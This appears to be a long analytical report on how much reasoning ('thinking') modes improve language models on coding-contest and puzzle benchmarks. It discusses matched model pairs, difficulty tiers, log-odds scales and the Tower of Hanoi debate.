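Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain from reasoning depends heavily on the choice of problems. On the harder problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues rated it 804 without reasoning and 992 with the maximum amount. Its pass rate on easy problems rose from 16.9% to 36.6%, a gain of about 20 points, compared with fewer than 4 on Vals AI's set. On medium problems it stayed at 1.4%, or one problem. The 188-point rating gain is still far smaller than those of the Qwen3 models. Reasoning evidently helped early Claude models less with contest problems, so a model described as a reasoning model won't necessarily have a large lead.

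No closed model released in 2026 is labeled on Vals AI's list as having reasoning turned off, partly because the strongest ones no longer offer that option. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had the same problem and tested Gemini 3 Flash because the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did not accept the "minimal" thinking level. The paper also cautions that the model still does a small amount of reasoning at "minimal".

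### Siblings trained apart

In July 2025, Alibaba stopped combining standard and reasoning modes in its main Qwen3 model. According to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*, the company decided to train the two versions separately to get the best quality from each. They are called Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507.

In *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give scores for these two and for their own family of coding models, IQuest-Coder-V1. Each size has an Instruct version and a Thinking version. The "Loop" model passes its text through the same layers twice.

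| Pair | Version 6, standard | Version 6, reasoning | Gain | Gain on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 51.8% | 74.1% | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1-7B | 24.6% | 36.6% | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1-14B | 40.0% | 66.3% | 26.3 | 34.8 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1-40B | 46.9% | 77.7% | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Loop | 48.5% | 81.1% | 32.6 | 31.0 |

All five reasoning models outscore their standard siblings, four of them by more than 20 points. The exact gains are unreliable, however. The gain is about nine points lower on version 6 than on version 5 for the 14-billion pair, and about nine points higher for the ordinary 40-billion pair. The scores are consistent with sets of roughly 170 problems each, and with so few problems, the random choice of problems can easily move a gain by five points.

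Separate training seems to have helped the standard Qwen model more than the reasoning one. On version 5, Instruct-2507 scores 53.9%, up from 35.3% for the earlier model with reasoning off, and Thinking-2507 scores 80.2%, up from 70.7% with reasoning on. The gap fell from 35 points to 26, although the figures come from different reports and the prompts may have differed. Thinking-2507 also had a limit of 81,920 tokens on coding tasks, according to Qwen's description of the model, compared with 32,768 for the earlier model.

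*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) independently tested the same Qwen siblings on *LiveCodeBench* problems from February to May 2025, in twelve programming languages, averaging ten runs. In Python, Thinking-2507 solved 74.0% and Instruct-2507 43.8%. In C++, the usual language of programming contests, the figures were 75.8% and 42.7%. Thinking-2507 therefore led by 30 to 33 points in these two languages, compared with 22 in the IQuest report.

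The reasoning model's Python score is almost the same in the two reports, but the standard model's is eight points lower in the independent test. The prompt is a plausible cause, because Ivanova and colleagues required models to output only the complete program. This stops a standard model from reasoning through the problem in its answer, but a reasoning model can still do so in its trace. They also used a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

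The gain also varies by programming language. It is 43 points in TypeScript and 41 in JavaScript, but about 8 in Ruby and Rust. The problems and the algorithms that solve them are the same in every language, so some failures must come from errors in using the language or following the required format. A gain on *LiveCodeBench* is therefore not purely a gain in algorithm design.

The IQuest siblings differ in their training as well as in the trace. After learning from examples with explicit working, the Thinking models went through reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, while the Instruct models went through reinforcement learning aimed at following instructions. The Thinking models' advantage is specific to contest-like problems, and they do worse on several other kinds of task, which suggests that their training was not simply better overall. On Terminal-Bench, which sets practical tasks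 at a computer's command line, the ordinary 40-billion-parameter Instruct model scores 52.5% and its Thinking sibling 30.0%. On Bird, a test of writing database queries, the scores are 70.5% and 53.6%. The advantage could still come partly from practice on contest-like problems, and comparing siblings cannot separate that from the effect of writing a trace.

### DeepSeek V3, its update and R1

In the ratings of Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 leads the original V3 by 885 points but V3's March 2025 update by only 458. The updated standard model thus closed nearly half the gap within three months, with no separate reasoning stage.

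The update was still a standard model, but it behaved somewhat more like a reasoning model. Its answers were about 2.7 times as long as the original V3's, though only a sixth as long as R1's. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) listed a "major boost in reasoning performance" as the first improvement, but still recommended the model, with the "DeepThink" option off, for tasks that don't need complex reasoning. The update raised V3's score on *LiveCodeBench* from 39.2% to 49.2%, according to DeepSeek's figures as reported in China Daily (2025).

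On Vals AI's easier set, the V3 update scores 65.5% and R1 scores 70.2%, a lead of 4.7 points for R1, which writes four times as many tokens. A comparison of only V3 and R1 could therefore make the effect of reasoning look huge or modest, depending on the V3 release and the set of problems.

Longer answers alone do not explain the improvement. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off wrote 3,554 tokens per problem, more than the V3 update, but was rated 180 points lower. How the model has learned to use the extra text seems to matter at least as much as having it.

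In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, reasoning and standard models still differed clearly in output length, but on easier problems their ranges nearly meet. Vals AI counted 3,530 tokens per problem for the reasoning model o4-mini and 2,670 for the standard model Kimi K2 Instruct.

### Is a brief mode a fair baseline?

The answer depends on what the comparison is for. Measuring how much working through a problem contributes requires a baseline that does as little of it as possible. A user choosing between products needs to know how well the best standard model does with no limit on the length of its response. A mode that a developer has trained to answer briefly suits the first purpose better than the second.

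The main case is DeepSeek-V4's Non-think mode, whose length penalty may have trained it to leave out working that would have helped. A standard model without that penalty might have done better, as the separately trained Qwen model did. But V4-Pro's 56.8% in this mode is higher than the version 6 score of any model labelled "Instruct" in the IQuest report. The best of those, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, scored 53.9%. V4-Pro is newer and far larger than these models, so the comparison doesn't prove that its Non-think mode is as good as it could be, but it does make it unlikely that most of the 33-point gain comes from neglect of that mode.

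Other evidence points to an error in the opposite direction, because switching reasoning off often fails to remove it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that, on a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the problems with thinking on, writing an average of 11,394 tokens per problem, and 24% with it off, writing 4,062. A direct answer needs far fewer than 4,000 tokens, so the model was evidently still working at length in its visible answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the "off" setting in released models of this type as a softened form of thinking. It proposes giving each mode its own copy of part of every layer, so that training one mode interferes less with the other.

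Further training can make the problem worse. If reinforcement learning in the standard mode rewards only correct answers, the model can learn to reason inside what should be a direct reply, much as R1 learned to write long traces. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) notes that one such training method, which set no cap on length, produced answers nearly as long with thinking off as with it on. Other developers cap the length to prevent this.

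*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that intervened on a model's weights, internal activity and attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in the text). The authors conclude that much of the improvement in the standard mode came about because the model drew on behaviour it already had in its reasoning mode. If so, a rising score with reasoning off doesn't necessarily show that the model has become better at answering directly.

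This kind of leakage makes the measured gain understate what reasoning contributes, because the baseline already includes some reasoning. A tight length limit or a prompt that allows only code makes the gain overstate the lead over a good standard model. With a code-only prompt, less reasoning probably leaks into answers to contest problems than into answers to mathematics problems, because the model has little room to work outside the program. The 35-point gain for the largest Qwen3 model is therefore closer to the effect of reasoning compared with writing code straight away. The 22-point gain for its separately trained successors is closer to what a user gives up by choosing the standard model.

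## Does the lead shrink as problems get harder?

The reasoning models' lead shrinks in percentage points, at least on the hardest problems, but it mostly doesn't shrink relative to what the standard model can solve. On the two benchmarks below, DeepSeek's reasoning models solve about twice as many easy problems as its standard models, and about four times as many at a harder level. An average such as DeepSeek-V4's 33-point gain doesn't show either pattern because it mixes problems of different difficulty.

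### A fixed lead on a curved scale

Under the Codeforces rating formula, the gap between two solvers' chances of solving a problem depends heavily on its difficulty, even when their ratings stay the same. The table below applies the formula to solvers rated 1000 and 1800.

| Problem's rating | Solver rated 1000 | Solver rated 1800 | Gap in points | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of failure rates |
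|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 9.0 | 1.1 | 91 |
| 1000 | 50.0% | 99.0% | 49.0 | 2.0 | 50.5 |
| 1400 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 81.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1800 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 49.0 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 2200 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.0 | 91 | 1.1 |
| 3000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 | 1.0 |

The lead is 800 rating points in every row. In percentage points, it is 9 on a problem rated 600, 82 on one rated 1400 and 0.1 on one rated 3000. The gap is widest halfway between the two solvers' ratings. It narrows on much easier problems because the stronger solver has almost no room left to improve (a ceiling effect), and on much harder ones because both solvers score near zero (a floor effect). The lead in percentage points would therefore grow with difficulty in a study that used problems rated 600 to 1400, but shrink in a study of the same two solvers on problems rated 1400 to 3000.

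As problems get harder, the lead grows when measured by the ratio of success rates but almost disappears when measured by the ratio of failure rates. The stronger solver's success rate starts at 1.1 times the weaker solver's and ends at 100 times, while the weaker solver's failure rate starts at 91 times the stronger solver's and ends almost equal to it.

Log-odds treat success and failure alike. The log-odds of a solve are the natural logarithm of its odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance 2.2 and a 99% chance 4.6, while 10% and 1% have the same values with a minus sign. In these terms the rating formula becomes a straight line:

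ln(P / (1 − P)) = (R − d) / 173.7,

where R and d are the solver's and the problem's ratings, as before, and 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Subtracting one solver's log-odds from the other's removes d. The gap between the two solvers in the table is therefore 800/173.7, or 4.6, on every problem. A log-odds gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 rating points.

Psychologists who design tests call this the Rasch model. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the responder's ability minus the item's difficulty (*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, 2026). An ability scale of this kind has no natural zero or unit (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026), so the numbers are a convention and only the differences between them carry information.

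Real problems may not fit the model. A common extension gives each problem a second number, its discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong solvers from weak ones. The log-odds gap between two solvers is then their difference in ability multiplied by the problem's discrimination. If success on hard problems depends more on luck, or on one insight that a strong solver can easily miss, the log-odds gap will shrink on those problems even though the solvers' abilities are the same as before.

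Some contestants suspect that something like this happens. The Codeforces user greateric complains that some problems are "hit or miss" and proposes an index that would give a problem 1 if it separated contestants as well as the rating formula predicts, and 0 if it were a coin flip for everyone. In the comments on Codeforces' announcement of problem ratings, another user thought the formula's predictions were too close to 0 and 1. If so, a real 800-point lead would produce a log-odds gap somewhat below 4.6.

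A constant log-odds gap is therefore a baseline that actual results need not match. It is a better baseline than a constant gap in percentage points, which cannot hold once the standard model scores zero and the reasoning model's score approaches zero.

### InteractBench

The best tier-by-tier data on a matched pair come from interactive problems, in which the program must uncover hidden information through a limited number of queries to the judge. In one example, the program must find the position of the third zero in a hidden row of eight zeros and ones. It can ask for the sum of any stretch of the row. The sum of the first five numbers shows how many of them are zeros, so each query can rule out about half of the remaining positions, and three queries are enough.

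Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, collected 322 such problems: 220 from Codeforces, 61 from the ICPC, 24 from the IOI and 17 from AtCoder. For each problem they built a local judge that answers a program's queries, counts them and rejects the program if it breaks the rules. Some judges adapt their answers to make the hidden object harder to identify, if the original problem allows it. The team tested each judge on 15 accepted human programs and 30 programs it should reject, half of them made by introducing small faults into other submissions. They sent the few dozen problems that still failed after three rounds of automatic repair to human experts.

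Experts also sorted the problems into 85 easy, 162 medium and 75 hard ones, going by the statement, the complexity of the expected solution and, where available, contest statistics. The model under test writes one C++ program and never sees the queries or the replies. Sixteen configurations took part, including DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on and off:

| Tier | Off | On | Gap in points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
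|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30.8% | 64.5% | 34 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 12.3% | 27.6% | 15 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 2.4% | 10.4% | 8 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

From the easy tier to the hard tier, the gap in percentage points falls by three quarters, while the ratio of success rates doubles. The log-odds gap falls and then rises, with no clear trend. If it had stayed at its easy-tier level, the model would have solved 36% of the medium problems and 9% of the hard ones with thinking on, given its results with thinking off. It actually solved 28% and 10%, which is below the prediction for medium problems and close to it for hard ones.

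The hard-tier comparison rests on few passing programs. Li and colleagues describe drawing ten programs per problem, but their published rates fit five programs per problem on 298 problems, the number left without the IOI tasks. If so, the hard tier has 67 problems and 335 programs per mode. With thinking on, 35 programs passed, spread over 16 problems, compared with 8 programs over 4 problems with thinking off. If the model had solved one more hard problem on all five attempts with thinking off, the ratio of pass rates would have been 2.7 instead of 4.3, and the log-odds gap 1.1 instead of 1.6. The gap in percentage points would have fallen only from 8 to a little under 7.

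Allowing for chance in which problems were selected, the rough 95% ranges for the lead are 22 to 46 points on the easy tier, 8 to 22 on the medium and 2 to 14 on the hard. For the log-odds gap, they are about 0.9 to 1.9, 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.3 to 2.8. These ranges are probably somewhat too wide, since both modes faced the same problems. The fall in points from easy to hard is much larger than chance would explain, but the log-odds gap could be constant, rising or falling, and the doubling of the ratio could also be due to chance.

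Pooling many problems into a tier also distorts the log-odds gap. If the solvers rated 1000 and 1800 attempt a tier in which half the problems are rated 600 and half 3000, their average success rates are 45.5% and 50%. That is a log-odds gap of 0.2, although the true gap on each problem is 4.6. Both solvers get nearly all of the easy problems and nearly none of the hard ones, so their averages are close. The wider the spread of difficulty within a tier, the more the pooled figure understates the lead. If the medium tier, by far the largest, also has the widest spread, this could account for its dip to 1.0. This distortion is also one reason not to convert the DeepSeek figures into ratings. They would come to 170 to 270 points, far below the 570 to 830 that the Qwen3 models gained on Codeforces.

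The same test included two Qwen3 models, each run in standard and reasoning modes. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 3.2% in standard mode and 23.7% in reasoning mode on easy problems, 1.7% and 6.5% on medium ones, and zero and 0.9% on hard ones. The 14-billion model scored 2.6% and 14.7% on easy problems and 1.0% and 4.0% on medium ones, and solved no hard problem in either mode. Between easy and medium problems, the log-odds gap between modes fell from 2.2 to 1.4 for the larger model and from 1.9 to 1.4 for the smaller. DeepSeek's gap fell too, so the lead narrowed a little for all three pairs even in log-odds, where it should have held steady. This is the best evidence in these data that the lead really shrinks, but it is weak. The standard Qwen modes solved only seven easy problems each and four or five medium ones, and all three pairs were tested on the same problems, so any quirks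 in the difficulty tiers affect them all.

Li and colleagues take the 14-billion-parameter model's two zeros as a sign that reasoning isn't enough without a strong base model. They may be right, but a steady lead could also produce two zeros. Suppose the standard mode solves 1 hard problem in 2,000 on average, and reasoning multiplies the odds by four, as it did on the medium tier. The reasoning mode would then solve about 1 in 500, and the most likely result of 335 attempts would still be no successes.

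Changing the scale cannot reveal a gap between two modes that both fail every problem. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) makes the same point about tests that are too easy. About a quarter of its simulated examinees answered everything correctly, and no statistical model can separate them because their answers are identical. Two modes that fail everything also have identical results. The log-odds of a zero success rate are minus infinity, so the gap between the modes is undefined.

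The gap in points shrinks much less when the reasoning model is strong enough to score well above zero on hard problems. GPT-5.2 with reasoning led the standard GPT-4.1 by 58 points on easy problems, 49 on medium ones and 34 on hard ones. This isn't a matched pair, since GPT-5.2 is a newer model, but it shows that how steeply the gap falls depends on the models compared as well as on the problems. One reasoning model may fail nearly all the problems in a "hard" tier while another solves a fair share of them.

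The prompt, like the one the Qwen team used with reasoning off, allowed only code, which may have widened all these gaps. It is unknown whether this restriction has a larger effect on hard problems than on easy ones.

### The same problems made easier

Comparisons between tiers are weakened by the fact that hard problems differ from easy ones in more than difficulty. Li and colleagues ran one experiment that avoids this weakness. They took 150 of their problems and gave the program the hidden data at the start, so it no longer had to use queries to find it. The rules for a correct answer stayed the same.

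DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 36.7% of these easier versions with thinking off and 56.0% with it on. On the original versions of the same problems, it solved 14.7% and 31.3%. Hiding the data reduced the gap from 19 points to 17, but raised the ratio from 1.5 to 2.1 and the log-odds gap from 0.8 to 1.0. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance, especially since the rates for the easier versions are consistent with testing only one program per problem. The results provide no evidence that the extra difficulty weakened the effect of reasoning.

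Qwen3-14B behaved differently. With the data revealed, its standard mode solved 18.0% and its reasoning mode 9.3%, but on the original problems the reasoning mode was ahead, 5.6% to 1.1%. Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal, which may come from a setting or an output problem in one of the runs. If the result is real, reasoning hurt this model on the easier versions and helped it on the harder ones.

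### AetherCode

*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses harder problems, 456 of them, from olympiads and university contests held between January 2024 and May 2025. Sixty-seven experienced contestants strengthened the tests until the tests accepted every correct program and rejected every wrong one among more than 30,000 human submissions. Weak tests matter most on hard problems, where plausible programs often fail because they are too slow, so the stronger tests make the small numbers in the upper tiers more believable.

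There are four tiers, based on expert judgement and contest results: 159 easy problems, 145 medium, 132 hard and 20 extreme. The extreme tier contains problems that no human contestant solved during the contest. Each model made four attempts at each problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens on its output. The nearest thing to a matched pair is DeepSeek's R1, in its May 2025 version, and the March 2025 version of V3:

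| Tier | V3 (standard) | R1 (reasoning) | Gap in points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20.8% | 46.2% | 25.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 4.0% | 16.0% | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 0% | 3.8% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Extreme | 0% | 0% | 0 | – | – |

The gap in points halves from easy to medium problems, falls by two thirds from medium to hard, and then disappears. From easy to medium, the ratio of the scores almost doubles, and the log-odds gap rises slightly, though that rise could easily be due to chance. Above medium difficulty, V3 scores zero, which makes both the ratio and the log-odds gap useless.

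A score of zero still limits how high V3's true success rate could be. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent problems in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. For 132 hard problems, the limit is 2.3%. (Counting all 528 attempts would give a lower limit, but four attempts at one problem aren't independent.) If V3's true rate were 2.3%, R1's lead would be a ratio of 1.7 and a log-odds gap of 0.5, both smaller than on the easier tiers. If it were below about 0.9%, both would be larger than on the medium tier. The hard tier is therefore compatible with either a shrinking or a growing lead. On the 20 extreme problems, the limit is 15% for each model, so the zero gap there is almost no evidence about how the lead changes.

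*AetherCode* includes one comparison in which both models still solve some hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-high beat the standard GPT-4.1 by 65.3% to 23.9% on easy problems, 32.1% to 5.7% on medium and 8.0% to 1.1% on hard. The gap falls from 41 points to 26 to 7, while the ratio rises from 2.7 to 5.6 to 7.3. The log-odds gap is 1.8, 2.1 and 2.1, close to the constant gap that the rating formula predicts for two solvers whose ratings differ by a fixed amount. This agreement could be partly luck, because the models differ in more than reasoning and GPT-4.1's hard score comes from about six successful attempts out of 528.

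o4-mini-high also solved 3.8% of the attempts on extreme problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2.5%. These amount to three successes and two out of 80, but they show that the tier was not out of reach for every reasoning model of the time.

The output limit probably makes the lead shrink faster. Reasoning models write longer traces on harder problems, so the limit likely cut off some of R1's attempts, more often in the upper tiers, but hardly any of V3's. These cutoffs lower the lead on every scale, including log-odds, and a reader could mistake their effect for a limit on what reasoning can do.

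### When a harder set shows a larger lead

Most of these tiers sit on the downward side of the curve, where standard models solve less than a third of the problems. On sets that models find easy, the lead grows as problems get harder. DeepSeek-V3.2 solves most problems in Vals AI's version of *LiveCodeBench* without thinking, and thinking adds only about 11 points. It adds 34 points on the easy tier of *InteractBench*, which is much harder for the model than *LiveCodeBench*, but only 8 on the hard tier. The two benchmarks differ in their prompts and type of problem, but the rating formula predicts this rise and fall.

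By late 2026, the leading models could solve nearly all ordinary interview-style problems. *PerfArena* (2026) reports acceptance rates for 13 models on 99 LeetCode problems, 33 at each difficulty level, with solutions in seven languages. Eleven models scored at least 90% at every level. GPT-6 Astra led the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini by 1 point on easy problems, 6 on medium and 26 on hard. The two models differ in size and generation, so these figures don't measure the effect of reasoning, but the lead grows with difficulty simply because nearly every model can solve the easy problems.

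Benchmarks set their difficulty cutoffs differently, so you can't tell from a tier's name which side of the curve a benchmark is on. *LiveCodeBench Pro* counts Codeforces problems rated up to 2000 as easy. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues, 2026) counts problems rated 1000 to 2000 as medium and those above 2000 as hard. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), the hard tier starts at 1901. A problem rated exactly 2000 is therefore easy, medium or hard, depending on the benchmark. Whether the lead shrinks on "hard" problems may also depend on the benchmark, even for the same pair of models.

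The lead at a given difficulty also changes as models improve. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 73 recent Codeforces problems rated roughly 2000 to 3100, nearly all of them hard by Baggio and colleagues' limits. It solved 80% of them on a single attempt. A standard model that scored near zero on such a set would now trail by almost 80 percentage points, whereas a year or two earlier both kinds of model would have scored near zero.

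Zhou and colleagues define their own tiers by Gemini's results, calling a problem easy if Gemini solved it more than 95% of the time and hard if it solved it at most 35% of the time. This suits their goal of improving on Gemini's single attempts, but it would be a poor way to study Gemini's lead over standard models. That lead could never exceed 35 percentage points on the hard tier, so part of any drop between tiers would come from the definition. Human ratings, or expert judgements made without looking at model results, avoid this problem.

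### Points, ratios or log-odds?

Percentage points are the right measure for deciding whether to pay for reasoning, because they show how many extra problems it solves. On *InteractBench*, turning on thinking yields about 34 more solutions per 100 easy problems and about 8 more per 100 hard ones. If the cost per problem were the same, the money would be better spent on hard problems only if a hard solution were worth more than four times as much as an easy one. Measured in percentage points, the results on both benchmarks strongly support the claim that the lead narrows.

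The ratio of success rates is useful to someone who can check programs and discard the wrong ones. On the hard tier, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one accepted program in about 42 with thinking off and one in 10 with it on. On the easy tier, it wrote one in 3.2 and one in 1.6. By this measure, reasoning makes a bigger difference on hard problems, and the R1 and V3 results show the same pattern. But these numbers are averages over a tier, and a model that has failed one problem 42 times may well fail it again. When most attempts succeed and each failure has serious consequences, the ratio of failure rates is more useful. On *LiveCodeBench*, thinking cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure rate to about a quarter, while its success rate rose by a factor of 1.6.

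Log-odds are the right measure for testing whether reasoning itself becomes less effective as problems get harder. They are also the best of the three measures for comparing benchmarks of different difficulty, as long as the counts are large enough. Neither dataset shows a clear decline on this scale. In *InteractBench*, the lead may shrink between the easy and medium tiers, but it shows no sign of shrinking on the hard tier. In *AetherCode*, it grows slightly until the standard model solves no problems. Measuring the lead on harder problems would require a benchmark with enough problems, and enough attempts at each, for the standard model to solve at least a few dozen of them.

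## Is there a difficulty at which reasoning stops helping?

Every reasoning model has a level of difficulty beyond which reasoning stops helping. In 2025, researchers found puzzles and programming problems so hard that every reasoning model they tested scored zero or close to it, leaving almost no lead over standard models. But on contest problems this level has risen so fast that it looks like a limit of particular models, not of reasoning. By the summer of 2026, a system built on a reasoning model was solving problems that none of the world's best contestants could solve in the same contest.

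### A puzzle that grows one disk at a time

The best-known argument that reasoning stops helping beyond some difficulty is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave language models gradually larger versions of four puzzles. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

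One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk can be moved at a time, and a disk can never be placed on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and move the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to write out every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

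Across the four puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues found that standard models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks, and the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

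Two further results suggested that these failures reflected more than ordinary difficulty. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model used fewer tokens to reason, although it had plenty left. When the prompt included the complete algorithm, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

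### Impossible crossings and long lists

Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the same month. In it, he credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and according to The Decoder he later called the piece a joke filled with errors. It still circulated widely, and parts of it were correct.

Lawsen was right that the original paper had counted unsolvable versions of a puzzle called River Crossing as failures. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes in a revised version of the paper, but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where the solution has only 11 moves, so the impossible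 sizes hadn't affected the conclusion.

His argument that output limits explain the Tower of Hanoi results is weaker. At his own estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the full 12-disk solution, yet accuracy had collapsed for most of the models before nine disks. He suggested that models cut their lists short on purpose, and quoted one model's output about stopping to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some of the failures. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, so the models usually failed by making a wrong move, not by leaving the list unfinished.

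*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule.

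The results for River Crossing were very different. Gemini had little trouble with the puzzles that used a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which is long but easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs or moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

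The sudden collapse in the Tower of Hanoi may have a simple explanation, which is that small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a list with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This imaginary model solves most six-disk puzzles and almost no nine-disk ones, although it is equally accurate on every move. Real models don't have a constant error rate, since Claude's near-perfect score at five disks is well above the imaginary model's 73%. But the table shows that a score can fall steeply without a sudden loss of ability.

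One invalid move can lead to more, as an example in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows. On the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, a small standard model, Qwen3-4B, makes 22 correct moves and then places disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continues with invalid moves up to move 63, where it declares the puzzle solved, although the shortest solution has 127 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by making R1 always choose its most likely next token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random sampling was not the main cause. But R1 could still get one move in a hundred wrong without random sampling, so the experiment doesn't rule out an accumulation of errors. The shortening of the reasoning traces is harder to explain this way, and it remains the best evidence that something other than accumulated errors was involved.

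### Writing out the moves or writing the program

In a programming contest, contestants would write a program that prints the 255 moves for an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than list the moves themselves. That program is a few lines long for any number of disks. Lawsen asked several of the same models for a program that solves 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy with answers of under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give exact figures.

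His test measures little of the ability to design algorithms, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues gave this as a reason for not allowing tools. They added that tools become valuable when the code for solving a problem is unknown and has to be developed, which is usually the case in contests.

The puzzles therefore mainly test whether a model can carry out a long procedure, while a contest mainly tests whether it can devise one. The experiment with the algorithm in the prompt supports this reading, since the models' difficulty evidently wasn't in finding the method. The two skills overlap, because a model that can't run code has to trace its program on the sample inputs itself, and it can lose track of the steps just as it does with the disks.

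Letting models run code greatly reduces this kind of failure. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests models on predicting the next step of a process of adjustable depth, where a random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. Without tools, Qwen's 30-billion-parameter Thinking model was well ahead of the Instruct version at shallow depths, but by a depth of 31 its accuracy had fallen almost to that of a trivial guess. When it could run code, it was nearly perfect at larger depths. The Instruct models also improved with code, but their accuracy still declined as depth increased. In this test, the reasoning model lost its lead only when it could not run code.

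### Zero on the hardest contest problems

Results on actual programming problems looked just as stark. In June 2025, all twenty models in *LiveCodeBench Pro* scored 0% on the hard tier, which consists of problems rated above 3000. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues say these usually depend on a very involved and non-obvious derivation, and even the strongest contestants sometimes leave them unsolved. With several attempts, the models scored considerably higher overall but still struggled with this tier.

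A score of zero on the hard tier is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% by the 3/n rule, if the tier had 71 problems, as the easy and medium tiers probably did. The hard tier may have had fewer. Ratings in the full set of 584 problems average 1827, with a standard deviation of 822, so if they are normally distributed, only about 45 problems are rated above 3000. With 45 problems, the upper limit would be nearly 7%.

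In any case, the models' ratings already predicted a score of about zero. The table below uses the Codeforces formula to give the chance of solving problems of three ratings, all at or above the bottom of the hard tier:

| Solver | Problem rated 3000 | Rated 3200 | Rated 3400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 2025 (889) | 0.0005% | 0.0002% | 0.00005% |
| o4-mini-high, 2025 (2116) | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
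| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Think High, 2026 (2919) | 39% | 17% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 (3471) | 94% | 83% | 60% |

With 71 problems rated 3200, a solver of o4-mini-high's strength would have an 87% chance of solving none. Its score of zero is therefore not evidence that there is a special barrier at 3000 or that reasoning had stopped helping. The formula puts o4-mini-high's chance of solving a given problem more than a thousand times higher than GPT-4.1's, but both chances are too small for a test of this size to show the difference (a floor effect).

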